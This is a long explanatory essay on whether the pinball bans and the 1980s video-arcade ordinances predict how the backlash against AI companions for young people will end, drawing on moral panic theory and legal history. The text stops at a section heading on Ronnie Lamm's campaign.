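# Do the pinball bans and the 1980s video-game panic predict the backlash against AI companions for young people?

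## Pinball, arcade games and AI companions: the three disputes

Around 1940 several large American cities banned pinball, mainly as a form of gambling but also to protect children. In the early 1980s some towns used local laws to keep teenagers away from video arcades. Since 2025 lawmakers in the United States and Britain have turned their attention to AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used to simulate a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. The alarm over coin-operated games faded. Pinball is legal again in most of the United States, and hardly anyone now worries about arcade games such as Pac-Man. Some commentators expect the alarm over AI companions to fade too.

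### What each product is

A pinball machine of the early 1930s was a small sloping board studded with nails, the "pins." The player used a spring-loaded plunger to shoot a ball up the right-hand side, and it rolled down among the nails until it dropped into a pocket worth a certain number of points. According to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *For Amusement Only*, pulling the plunger was basically the player's only action. The Strong National Museum of Play's *Pinball in America* dates the first coin-operated versions to 1931 and says Baffle Ball, an early title, sold 50,000 units. People bet on the results. Klein (2016), in *That Time America Outlawed Pinball*, lists prizes ranging from free games and gum to jewelry and chinaware.

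In 1947 Harry Mabs, a designer at the Chicago manufacturer Gottlieb, fitted a machine named Humpty Dumpty with six flippers, small bats that the player worked by pressing buttons on the cabinet. A player could now hit the ball back up the board and aim it. This mattered in law because California, for one, prohibited machines on which chance predominated and left games of skill alone. The ruling that ended the Los Angeles ban, the Supreme Court of California's *Cossack v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), rested on a trial court's finding that pinball had been predominantly a game of chance before flippers and predominantly one of skill afterward. (The trial court put the change in 1948, a year late by the museum's dating.)

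Pinball involved some skill even before machines had flippers. According to the Pacific Pinball Museum, a witness named Lloyd Federmeyer played a machine without flippers at a 1934 gambling trial in Los Angeles. He repeatedly called his shots and then made them, and the courtroom applauded. The dissenting judge in the 1974 case also pointed out that players had always tilted and nudged the machines.

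A video arcade in 1982 was a room of coin-operated games, often in a shopping mall, where young people played Pac-Man, Donkey Kong or Tempest and competed for the high score. They came for the score and the company rather than a payout, and adults had other objections. Michael Newman, who wrote a book on early video games, lists many of them in Smithsonian magazine's *Children of the ‘80s Never Fear*: damaged eyes, addiction, aggression, poor schoolwork, and arcades full of drug dealers. Newman thinks the restrictions had less to do with the games than with teenagers hanging about, skipping school and making noise. Ordinances could restrict arcades but could not remove the consoles that millions of homes already had by then.

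The company Bally links the pinball and arcade disputes. A 1942 photograph shows New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, knocking over a confiscated Bally machine. Forty years later, Bally owned the arcade chain that was fighting an age limit in Mesquite, Texas.

AI companions need neither a coin nor a public place. On Character.AI, one of the most popular services, a user picks or invents a character and exchanges messages with it. A large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, writes each reply to suit the user's last message. Chatbots have existed since at least 1966, when an MIT professor built ELIZA. But Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* that traditional chatbots followed scripts and supplied information, whereas developers create companions to form emotional attachments. Torney (2025) told the US Senate Judiciary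 Committee that companions do this by talking about their own feelings, constantly affirming the user's, and asking follow-up questions that keep the conversation going.

Some AI companions are dedicated apps, such as Character.AI and Replika. Others are general-purpose chatbots that some people also use for company. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI companion to a teenager who confides in it every night, but a homework tool to one who asks it about algebra. The two deaths that have drawn the most attention involved one product of each kind. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character, as Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* recounts. Adam Raine, who was 16, had been talking to ChatGPT.

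Writers disagree about what counts as an AI companion. Torney includes a general-purpose chatbot whenever someone uses it for emotional support. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, includes only systems designed specifically to simulate a relationship, and complains that most bills ignore the difference. Yu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, while Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* cites one in which 15% of teenagers used chatbots for companionship. Much of that gap probably comes from what each survey counted. Whichever definition is used, the use of chatbots for emotional support is growing. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) puts the share of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice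 at about one in five, up from about one in eight a year earlier.

### A short chronology

- December 1939: Los Angeles voters banned pinball and similar machines from public places, by about 161,000 votes to 113,000. The mayor had urged the measure on the ground of petty gambling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From the Archives* (2018).
- January 1942: New York City police began raiding candy stores, bars and bowling alleys. Klein reports that they took 2,000 machines, perhaps a fifth of the city's total.
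- June 1974: The California Supreme Court struck down the Los Angeles ban as applied to games of skill.
- 1976: The New York City Council legalized pinball after a skilled player, Roger Sharpe, showed that he could aim the ball. Chicago lifted its own ban in 1977, as Northern Public Radio (2021) notes.
- 1982: The US Supreme Court returned the Mesquite case to a lower court. The city had barred people under 17 from Bally's arcade unless a parent or guardian came with them.
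- 2024: Setzer killed himself, and his mother sued the company behind Character.AI.
- September 2025: Raine's father testified before a Senate committee about his son's relationship with ChatGPT, as Jarvis (2025), in *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here’s What We Can Do*, describes.
- Autumn 2025: California passed SB 243, which obliges companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to ban AI companions for minors.
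- June 2026: The British government said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
- August 2026: Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in the American states.

The best-known pinball bans date from about 1939 to 1942 and were still in force in the 1960s, before ending in the 1970s. They are easy to place a generation too late because so much of the surviving record of enforcement comes from the 1950s and 1960s. State troopers confiscated machines in the village of Pulaski, New York, in June 1961, according to a court decision published by Leagle, a legal database. Congress was still taking evidence on how to tell a gambling pinball machine from a harmless one in January 1962, as the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Gambling Devices* (1962)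 records. Some towns did act later, including Kokomo, Indiana, which banned pinball in 1955, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Pinball Is Finally Legal Again in This Indiana City*.

Popular histories also get the order of events wrong. Klein and the Strong museum both say Los Angeles followed New York, but Los Angeles voted two years before the New York raids. Klein attributes those raids to a council vote on January 21, 1942. Meares, in *A Menace to Society*, credits a judge, Ambrose Haddock, who ruled that month that all pinball machines were gambling devices. The New York Supreme Court's opinion in *Savoy Vending Co. v. Valentine* (1942) supports Meares, since it records an allegation that the police stepped up their seizures immediately after a magistrate's ruling under the state Penal Law.

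New York imposed its pinball ban on a different kind of machine, but the ban also covered machines with flippers, which players could control, for almost thirty years. The bans in the two largest cities lasted about 35 years, so if restrictions on AI companions lapsed on the same timescale, they would last about as long.

### The forecast

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about a supposed threat to society in which the alleged harm exceeds the harm the evidence supports. This gap, called disproportion, separates a panic from justified alarm.

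Calling the reaction to AI companions a moral panic means taking a position on how much harm they do. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) does so openly, citing findings that early fears about AI companions, such as isolation and the replacement of human relationships, are frequently exaggerated. Others argue from precedent. The Philosophical Salon describes chatbots as "simply the latest targets" in a series that includes Dungeons & Dragons, heavy metal and the violent video games of the 1990s. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists them after dime novels and comic books. A Freethink essay argues that "We've been through this cycle before" and compares the Setzer lawsuit with earlier suits that blamed a suicide on a song, a game or a television show, and which generally failed.

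Applied to coin-operated games and set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The earlier alarms, over pinball and arcade games, were exaggerated.
2. The restrictions fell away and the trade survived.
3. The present alarm over AI companions is of the same kind.
4. So it will end the same way.

Judging whether the old alarms were exaggerated requires comparing what people alleged at the time with the evidence, including case reports, surveys of arcade players and experiments. Pinball is an awkward example for the forecasters because players did bet on the machines and operators did pay out. Any exaggeration was in the scale of the harm or in further allegations, such as La Guardia's claim that the industry took millions of dollars a year from schoolchildren's lunch money.

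The forecast is better supported on the fate of the restrictions and the trade, which can be traced through ordinances, court rulings and sales figures. There were exceptions, such as Kokomo, which kept its ban for 61 years, and Oakland, California, which did not legalize pinball until 2014. The reasons for the reversals matter as much as the dates. The California court based its decision on the flipper. New York's council acted during a bankruptcy crisis, and Klein reports that it expected to raise $1.5 million by charging a license fee on each machine. Neither body had to decide that the fears of 1940 had been mistaken. Legalization did not make pinball prosper, because video games were soon displacing the machines in arcades.

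Someone can also think that lawmakers overreact to new technology without expecting their laws to disappear. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the case for it. But Dickinson worries that the resulting rules become hard to change, protect the largest companies and go out of date without anyone updating them. If that is right, the restrictions on AI companions could remain after the alarm subsides.

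Most of the disagreement is over whether the present alarm is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Theories of panic are relevant to that question, as are case reports, surveys and product tests of chatbots. Court rulings are relevant too, because judges have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech in the sense that a song is. Even writers who dislike the new laws concede some differences. The Cato Institute calls some of the concerns "quite distinct," among them whether a child understands the difference between a chatbot and a human being. Ambrose warns against moral panic but accepts that children have died or badly injured themselves partly because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and that companies and lawmakers must respond. On the other side, After Babel's *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions* argues that a video game does what its programmers wrote, whereas nobody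 can fully explain why a language model produces a given reply. Gray, who is skeptical of such alarms, observes in *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media* that most of the older ones concerned the corruption of children's morals, while the most recent concerns their mental wellbeing, a different alleged harm that requires different evidence.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if pinball and arcade games are a fair sample of past alarms about children. There is reason to doubt that they are. People remember an alarm as a panic because it came to look foolish, and they use other names for alarms that proved justified, so a list of past panics leaves out the justified ones. This is selection bias, an error that arises when cases are chosen in a way that is linked to the answer.

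Advocates of early regulation prefer social media as the precedent. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report an $18 billion settlement in which Meta agreed to change its platforms. They quote advocates who regret that action took so long and want to move sooner on AI. Freethink's essay, written about a year earlier, lists the same concern about social media among the moral panics.

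## What theories of moral panic lead one to expect

The forecast that the alarm over AI companions will pass draws on the idea of moral panic, which sociologists have been refining for more than fifty years. Their accounts of how panics begin fit the coin-operated games fairly well, but those of how panics end give less reason to expect the current alarm to pass than the term "moral panic" suggests.

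### Stages, media panics and cycles

Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British alarm of the 1960s over the Mods and the Rockers, two youth styles whose followers caused disturbances at seaside resorts. A newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history," and there were rumors that the army was sending troops. About five years later both groups had all but vanished from public attention. Cohen generalized from the episode to a sequence:

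1. A condition, an episode or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values.
2. The mass media present it in a simplified, stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it.
4. Recognized experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The threat disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

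The sixth stage has three possible endings, and only the first two resemble what the forecasters expect. Cohen added that some panics leave lasting changes in law and social policy. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, gives these lasting changes more weight, citing, for example, how repeated alarms about sex offenders built up a system of supervision and confinement that outlived each outcry. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, give an older example, the Mann Act, which Congress passed in 1910 during a scare about gangs that kidnapped women into prostitution. By their account, nobody ever found a case of such a kidnapping, and the act is still law.

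In a later introduction to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen offered four explanations for why panics end and called them guesswork. People get bored; different worries come into fashion; the danger fizzles out or the people who warned of it lose their credibility; or the public accepts the information and absorbs it into ordinary life. Only the third explanation has much to do with whether the warning was true, so when an alarm fades, that is weak evidence that it was exaggerated.

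Cohen's book dealt with groups of people, and the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted the model to new media. According to The Philosophical Salon's summary of her 1999 essay, a "media panic" is a reaction in which people see a new form of communication as a threat to values, social cohesion or mental wellbeing, and blame it for troubles with deeper causes. A chapter in *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* describes the same adaptation and observes that twentieth-century critics judged each new medium by what it might do to the morals of children and teenagers, especially boys.

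Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes these panics as a four-stage cycle in which researchers play a part. In the first stage, people start to worry about a technology they think they cannot control. In the second, politicians win attention by taking up the worry, then hand the search for answers to scientists. In the third, the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. In the fourth, their results arrive too late to guide policy, and the worry moves on to a newer technology.

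The reaction to radio followed much of this pattern. In 1941 an American pediatrician, Mary Preston, concluded from a study of hundreds of children that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Later researchers asked nearly the same question about comic books, television, video games and social media. According to Orben, the evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases, and people instead became more worried about something else.

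Familiarity with a technology probably reduces alarm about it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, and notes that complaints about the printing press largely stopped once it was no longer new. If so, alarm over AI companions should weaken as today's teenagers become parents, whatever effect the products have had on them. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some other worries over AI may fade in the same way, as fears about privacy did once people got used to portable cameras and, later, drones.

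Meta's 2026 settlement over social media fits Orben's cycle poorly. In that cycle, a new technology draws worry away from the old one, so concern about social media should have ebbed once chatbots arrived. The settlement came two years after Sewell Setzer's death made chatbots a public issue, though Orben allows that an old worry can take some time to fade.

### The five criteria, applied to the arcades

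A sequence of stages describes how a panic unfolds but does not give a test for recognizing one. Goode and Ben-Yehuda supplied a test with five criteria, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, treats as the American version of the theory beside Cohen's British one. The criteria are:

- Concern: people are anxious about some conduct or event.
- Hostility: they are angry at those they hold responsible, whom Cohen called "folk devils."
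- Consensus: there is wide, though not necessarily total, agreement that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportion: the alarm exceeds what a realistic appraisal of the harm would support.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can die down just as fast.

The arcade scare of 1982 easily meets the first of these. Reason's *A Short History of Game Panics* quotes a Long Island mother who told the New York Times that year that arcades "mesmerize our children," "addict them," teach gambling and breed aggression. Around the same time, the US surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, said young players were getting hooked "body and soul." Residents in many places fought over zoning and permits to keep arcades away.

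Hostility is harder to find in the arcade scare, which on a strict reading does not meet this criterion. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and several groups associated with the arcades partly fit that role. Parents feared that drug dealers and other bad company might turn up at arcades, but these people had nothing to do with the games. The arcades were local businesses. Teenagers were supposed to be the victims, although much of the annoyance was with them.

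There was consensus in some towns but not in others. Permit disputes had people on both sides, and millions of people were happily playing Pac-Man. Goode and Ben-Yehuda would not treat this disagreement as evidence against a moral panic, since they say that panics usually take hold in particular parts of a society and leave others puzzled by the concern. But that makes the consensus criterion easy to meet, since a few alarmed town councils would be enough.

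The video-game scare was volatile. It rose with the arcade boom of the early 1980s and, according to Reason, petered out before the arcades did. But the pinball bans outlasted any burst of alarm by decades, so a volatile scare can still produce durable ordinances.

The remaining criterion is disproportion, and newspaper reports from 1982 are not enough to judge it. The Long Island mother made four separate claims, about fascination, addiction, gambling and aggression, and other parents added drugs and truancy. Each claim needs to be checked separately, for example by testing whether arcade players skipped school more than other teenagers of the same age, or whether they became more aggressive after playing. Until someone compares the allegations with surveys and experiments, the arcade scare clearly meets two criteria and partly meets two others, while disproportion, the most important, remains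 undecided.

Disproportion is the most important criterion because a justified alarm can meet the other four. If a toy turned out to be poisonous, parents would be anxious and angry at the manufacturer, nearly everyone would agree that something should be done, and the outcry would start suddenly and stop when shops withdrew the toy. Only comparing the alarm with the harm would show that this was not a panic.

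### Does the label assume what it should prove?

Critics of the theory have focused on the criterion of disproportion. They argue that calling an alarm a panic already implies that it is out of proportion, and that sociologists tend to use the word before anyone has measured the harm. Some also argue that disproportion can't be measured, because public fear and physical damage have no common unit. Cohen took the objection seriously and asked on what grounds the sociologist's view should always be the correct one. He also conceded that scholars have mostly applied the label to conservative causes they already disliked.

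Cohen replies that many alarms include claims that anyone can check. If records show that about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, a newspaper that says bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is exaggerating, and readers don't need a special theory of society to see that. Goode adds that some critics contradict themselves. They say that fear and harm cannot be compared, but they also say that the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s was a reasonable response to the danger, which is a comparison of the two.

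The reply works when there is a number to check. It works less well for the worry that a teenager who confides in a chatbot will not learn how to get along with people, and Cohen admits that statistics do not capture questions of symbolism and emotion. Numbers can also mislead. Goode and Ben-Yehuda contrast an official estimate that traffickers brought 50,000 people a year into the United States with the very few victims the authorities found, and conclude that the problem was tiny. That follows only if the authorities would have found most of the victims, but traffickers hide them. Conversations with a chatbot are private too. Setzer's parents learned how attached their son was to the character only after his death. A low count of known cases would therefore not show how common such attachments are.

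Where nobody has good figures, Goode suggests looking for clues that a fear is exaggerated. Some are about tone, such as words like "epidemic" and "plague," or activists who attach their own cause to the issue. These clues are weak, since people also use strong words about real disasters. Two others are about the harm itself. One is that horrifying stories turn out to be false, as when American newspapers reported in the 1960s that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun. The other is that people present an unusual bad outcome as typical.

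A British murder case shows how a false story can spread. After two ten-year-olds killed the toddler James Bulger in 1993, the trial judge said he suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers linked the killing to *Child's Play 3*, a horror film that one boy's father was said to have rented, and The Sun staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later, according to Cohen, a senior police officer said that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found no sign that the boys had watched the film or anything like it.

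These clues give a mixed result for the alarm over AI companions. In *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, McLean calls cases like Setzer's tragic but relatively rare, but also says that the emotional development of an entire generation is at stake. Garland regards this step from a particular case to a sickness in society at large as an essential feature of a moral panic that the five criteria leave out. McLean's broader claim might still be correct, but it needs evidence about ordinary users, which rare cases cannot provide.

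A moral panic can also concern a real danger. Goode and Ben-Yehuda give the example of methamphetamine, which is dangerous even though reports that a single try produced instant addiction were exaggerated. Someone could likewise believe that AI companions have contributed to some deaths and that much of the talk about them is overblown. That person would have no reason to expect every restriction to disappear, because a real danger would remain after the exaggeration faded.

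Cohen was just as interested in underreaction. Staff in British children's homes abused children, and for years officials disbelieved the children's complaints. Cohen called this response "a chilling denial." A theory built to expose overreaction is of little use for spotting such cases, and Garland warns against attributing to panic what may be a rational reaction to an underlying problem.

### What a list of panics leaves out

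The usual argument from history lists past alarms instead of measuring them. Reason's list runs from pinball through the 1976 driving game *Death Race* and *Grand Theft Auto* to online poker. Burton's *Playing a Dangerous Game* (2025) covers a similar period, from *Death Race* to the 1999 Columbine school shooting, and describes campaigners who used stereotypes of gamers for their own gain. The entries may all be accurate, but the way alarms are chosen for the list is a problem.

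Lists of past moral panics can make a new alarm look less credible than it is, because they leave out alarms that were justified. Suppose people raised 20 alarms about products for the young, and half were justified. Nobody calls a justified alarm a panic, so the lists contain only the ten mistaken ones. A reader who relies on these lists would conclude that the next alarm is almost certainly false, but if it is like the earlier 20, it has an even chance of being right.

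Now suppose instead that 18 of the 20 were justified. The lists shrink to two entries, but the share of justified alarms on them is still zero. Because of this selection bias, it would be zero whatever the true share was, so the lists contain no information about the true share. Selection for real lists is not quite so strict. Reason, for instance, includes a pornographic game from 1982 and agrees with critics that it was racist. But a warning about teenage smoking could never qualify for a list of panics, because smoking turned out to be as harmful as warned.

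A better way to use history is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. One could take every new medium that became popular with children, including those that nobody now mentions as a panic, and check whether the fears about each proved right. Orben's examples come close to this, since they include the novel, radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. But Orben finds that people dropped most of these questions without answering them. Researchers fought over television violence for decades, for example. An American task force named it as a major contributor to violence, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. A fair count would probably have to list many of the fears as unresolved.

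### Games or social media?

Social media is the latest and most disputed entry on such a list. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who campaign against phone-based childhood, argue in an introduction to McLean's essay that it is the right precedent for AI companions. They say many of the same companies are making both products and are again promising to relieve loneliness, earning money by holding users' attention, and letting children sign up without their parents' knowledge. They think lawmakers let social media become so embedded in children's lives that it is now very hard to remove, and that there is still time to prevent this with AI companions. McLean's proposals include enforced age limits with age verification and a ban on sexualized characters on services that minors can access.

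AI companions resemble social media more closely than arcades on several points. An arcade closed when the mall did, but teenagers can use a chatbot, like a social-media feed, on a phone in their bedrooms at night. McLean reports that, according to Character.AI, users who had sent a first message spent an average of more than two hours on the service. But similar products do not necessarily do the same harm, and McLean acknowledges that researchers have published little so far on how AI companions affect teenagers.

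Other writers also group social media with chatbots, but draw the opposite conclusion. Freethink says flatly that social media does not lead to poor mental health in the young. The Philosophical Salon calls the chatbot alarm a textbook media panic and describes Setzer's attachment to a character as a symptom of troubles he already had. It also says that such products can amplify those troubles. This is a significant concession, because a product that makes vulnerable teenagers worse is harming them even if it did not make them vulnerable.

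So the choice of precedent depends partly on whether social media harmed young people, on which the two camps disagree. The lawsuits against social-media companies do not resolve the question, because a company can pay to end a case without any finding about the average teenager.

Orben, who belongs to neither camp, treats technology panics as a recurring pattern but also argues that harmful technologies will come eventually, if they are not here already, and that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time firm evidence arrives. Orben also rejects sweeping precaution, and would have lawmakers act early on incomplete evidence, watch the results and correct the rules as they learn. Someone who accepts the theory of technology panics can therefore favor early restrictions on AI companions, as long as those restrictions are easy to revise.

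### Five expectations

Freethink proposes that people decide in advance what would convince them that AI is or is not a problem for young people. The forecast can be tested the same way. If the alarm over AI companions is following the same course as the alarm over coin-operated games, five things should happen.

1. **Restrictions are patchy and lapse.** Rules should differ from place to place, as ordinances on arcades did, and fall out of use once attention moves on. Laws that spread, converge and still have active enforcement long after the headlines have stopped would count against the forecast. A law's survival for a year or two would mean little, given how long pinball had to wait.

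2. **Courts cut them back.** Goode counts proposals to suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees among the signs of a panic, and judges can be expected to strike some of these down. According to Freethink, earlier lawsuits over songs and games failed because the law protected the works as speech and because the families could not show that the works had caused the deaths. Rulings that uphold age limits, or that treat a chatbot as a defective product, would break the pattern. A court can also strike down a badly drafted law against a real danger, so a defeat in court says more about the future of the law than about the size of the harm.

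3. **Alarming stories do not hold up.** Once someone checks the records, the worst cases should look like the story about *Child's Play 3*. Transcripts that confirm what the families allege would count against the forecast, though they would still leave open how far the chatbot caused what followed.

4. **Systematic research finds little harm.** This is the most direct test of disproportion, and a lack of studies does not pass it. Freethink asks for decent sample sizes, clinically validated measures and effects large enough to matter. Orben would add that a study should look at a particular use by a particular group over a stated period, and should ask whether the product makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers seek out the product. An average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a small minority, so the forecast also needs the results for vulnerable users to be reassuring.

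5. **The trade recovers.** Protest sometimes even helped to sell games: Reason reports that the outcry over *Death Race* brought its manufacturer more business. A lasting fall in young people's use of AI companions, or a decision by the main companies to stop offering them to minors, would count against the forecast. Healthy sales would not show that the alarm was false, because social media also kept its young users through years of criticism.

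## Pinball bans and arcade ordinances, 1939 to 1983

If the alarm over coin-operated games is a good guide to the current alarm over AI companions, restrictions on those games should have differed from place to place and lapsed once people stopped worrying. They did differ. Each American city decided for itself whether to ban pinball, and towns set age limits for video games that ranged from 16 to 21. It is less clear that the restrictions lapsed as worry faded, because the pinball bans in Los Angeles and New York ended in the 1970s, but some smaller places kept theirs for another forty years.

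### Why cities banned pinball

On December 10, 1939, Los Angeles voters approved a measure against pinball. The next morning's Los Angeles Times reported that it also covered marble boards, scoop claws and similar devices, and that the police could now seize any of them as a nuisance in a public place. Seizing a machine was easier than catching someone betting on it, and Mayor Fletcher Bowron and the Police Commission had argued that gambling on the machines was so widespread that there were not enough police to stop it.

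In New York the campaign was also about organized crime. Fiorello La Guardia, who became mayor in 1934, had already driven slot machines out of the city. The gangster Frank Costello had filled bars, barbershops and candy stores with them, according to a conference paper on City Tech OpenLab. Slot-machine owners often had their machines dispense mints so they could call them vending machines. Costello's crew put stickers on its machines, and the police had orders to destroy any without one. After La Guardia's election Costello moved the business to Louisiana, and people who still wanted to gamble turned to pinball. By 1941 New York had an estimated 11,000 or more pinball machines, according to Untapped New York's *Why Pinball Was Illegal in NYC For 34 Years*.

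Pinball could work much like a slot machine. A player with a high score won free games and sold them back to the bartender or clerk for cash. The City Tech paper cites a critic who calculated in 1965 that some gambling models could count up to 999 free games, worth $99.90 at a dime each, which was more than a comparable slot machine paid. From the outside, these models looked like machines that gave a couple of free games for fun. A police officer had to open the machine and know what to look for to tell the difference.

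That is the best argument for banning every pinball machine and not just the crooked ones. The argument based on organized crime is weaker. The paper describes Costello's slot machines in detail, but it connects pinball to the mob mostly through shared factories and distributors in Chicago, and it acknowledges that some pinball manufacturers had no such ties. A blanket ban also punished those manufacturers and any shopkeeper who had never paid out winnings.

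Children were a secondary part of the case against pinball. City officials said pinball gave children a taste for gambling and led them to steal coins to play. The machines stood in places where children went. According to the City Tech paper, candy stores with penny slot machines put stools in front of them so that small children could reach.

The raids began on January 21, 1942, when a magistrate ruled that all pinball machines were gambling devices. The New York Sun reported 2,196 seizures the next day. The United States had been at war for six weeks, and Untapped New York reports that the police donated 3,000 pounds of steel balls from the machines to the war effort. The City Tech paper adds that officers got thousands of billy clubs made from the legs, and it suggests that the war helped La Guardia win the public over. If so, some of the support for the ban had little to do with gambling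 or children.

### How the pinball bans ended

Accounts of New York's repeal disagree about whether Roger Sharpe played for the council in April or May of 1976, and about whether the vote was 6–0 or 30–6. Both disagreements probably come from confusing a committee with the full council. *Roger Sharpe Featured on CBS Morning Show* (Harding, 2026) says Sharpe played on April 2, as does *Commemorate the Shot that Saved the Game with ‘Pinball’* (MPI, 2026), from the film company behind a movie about the event. He played for a council committee, so the 6–0 vote that 99% Invisible attributes to the city council was almost certainly the committee's. The full council voted 30–6 in May. The City Tech paper puts the demonstration in May and says Mayor Abraham Beame signed the law on August 1.

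Sharpe's famous shot came about six weeks before the council vote that ended the ban. Gary Stern, the president of the manufacturer Stern Pinball, discusses that vote in a letter that appears in RePlay Magazine's *Stern Recalls Pinball Bans, Reversals in Letter to RePlay*. Citing a New York Times report of May 14, 1976, he says the council ended the ban to raise revenue, not because Sharpe had shown pinball to be a game of skill. Stern is credible on this point because his account goes against his business interest: he also says that stories about skill make pinball more popular. The council expected $1.5 million a year, which at the $50 license fee that Klein reports would have required 30,000 machines, nearly three times as many as the city had in 1941.

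Chicago came close to legalizing pinball in the same year. Mayor Richard J. Daley wanted to end the ban and tax the machines, which was expected to raise $1 million a year. At a committee hearing in November 1976, Alderman Ed Burke helped delay the plan by warning that organized crime would benefit and that schoolchildren would spend their lunch money on the game. La Guardia had made the same two arguments in the 1940s, but this time they delayed legalization by only about two months. *Pinball was banned in Chicago, Los Angeles, and New York City* dates the repeal to January 1977.

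7 Day Adventurer's *Pinball in the Drain* (2020) attributes the delay in Chicago to officials who still associated pinball with "nests of gangs and drugs." But the phrase comes from Alderman Patrick Huels, who used it in July 1981, four years after the city legalized pinball, to support a proposal to stop anyone under 18 from playing. So the worry about children survived the repeal, and pinball's opponents had moved from a ban for everyone to an age limit.

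Money mattered in Chicago too. The manufacturers Bally and Williams had factories in the ward of another alderman, Dick Mell, and together with Gottlieb they hired a law firm to lobby the council. Stern guesses that the factory jobs influenced the vote. By then the business was also big enough to be worth taxing. WTTW's *These Things Are Works of Art* (2024) calls the 1970s pinball's peak, and Sharpe remembers machines in every pizza joint and laundry.

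Bans lingered in other places. Kokomo's council unanimously adopted a pinball ban in 1955, when the city had licensed more than 100 machines, and the ban lasted until 2016. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the mayor and council regarded the machines as games of chance, even though flippers had given players control of the ball eight years earlier.

Oakland banned pinball in the 1930s because bartenders and store owners were paying winners in cash (Reason, *Oakland Gets Ready to Legalize Pinball*), but people kept playing. By the time the council agreed to lift the ban in June 2014, the city had rarely enforced it for decades. An official called the ban "outdated," and the council dealt with it while amending other gambling laws (TheBlaze, *After 80 Years of Being Banned This Classic Game Is Finally Allowed*, 2014).

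Even when nobody enforces an old ban, officials can use it again. TheBlaze reports that Beacon, New York, still had a pinball ban in 2014 and had shut down an arcade museum a few years earlier for having the machines. In Alameda, next to Oakland, the Pacific Pinball Museum had to remove the coin slots from its machines.

### Age limits, hours and distances

Mesquite, Texas, passed the best-known arcade ordinance in 1973, before the arcade boom. Its age limit applied to both pinball and video games. *Court To Rule on Age-Limit Law for Video-Game Parlors* (Heard, 1981) traces the dispute to 1976, when the Aladdin's Castle arcade chain became involved. By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court in November 1981, towns across the country were writing their own rules.

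Nobody seems to have counted the arcade ordinances. *Stay Clear of Video-Game Conflicts, Researcher Warns School* (Heard, 1982) reports an April 1982 estimate by Stephen Cook, a publicist for the coin-operated game trade, that cities in every state except perhaps Hawaii had passed them. Cook sorted the ordinances into age limits, caps on the number of machines in a given space, "exorbitant" license fees, and outright bans. He had a reason to make the threat look large, but the surviving examples vary enough to show that there was no common model.

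- Willingboro, New Jersey, taxed the machines and let nobody under 21 play them. Nashua, New Hampshire, set the age at 16, and Mesquite at 17 for anyone without a parent or guardian. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Pac-Man Perils*, a television program of December 29, 1982, gave all three limits.
- Boston allowed players up to the age of 16 into arcades only between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. on school days, according to the radio station WBSM. That year state legislators also stopped the licensing of machines in residential areas.
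- San Francisco, under Mayor Dianne Feinstein, kept arcades away from schools and parks and barred children from playing during school hours. SFist's *When San Francisco Banned Arcades and Blamed Tommy Guerrero* (2025) says that it became harder to open an arcade there than a liquor store.
- Long Beach, California, tried to keep children away from the machines in liquor stores during school hours.
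- Marshfield, Massachusetts, banned coin-operated video games from its businesses altogether.

Other places considered regulation but voted it down. Lexington, Kentucky, licensed 24 arcade cabinets in 1978 and 1,548 in the first three months of 1982. Councilman John Wigginton proposed what he called a plan to cure "Pac-Man fever," and the council considered age limits and a ban on play during school hours. It rejected regulation in a split vote, according to the Kentucky Historical Society's *Video Invasion*. In Britain, a bill to control Space Invaders and other electronic games got 94 votes in the House of Commons in 1981 and lost by 20, according to Guinness World Records' *First arcade videogame debated in Parliament*.

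The reasons officials gave had changed since 1940. With no payouts to object to, towns complained mostly about where the machines stood and who was watching the children there. Most of the ordinances also dealt with the location.

### Ronnie Lamm's campaign in Brookhaven

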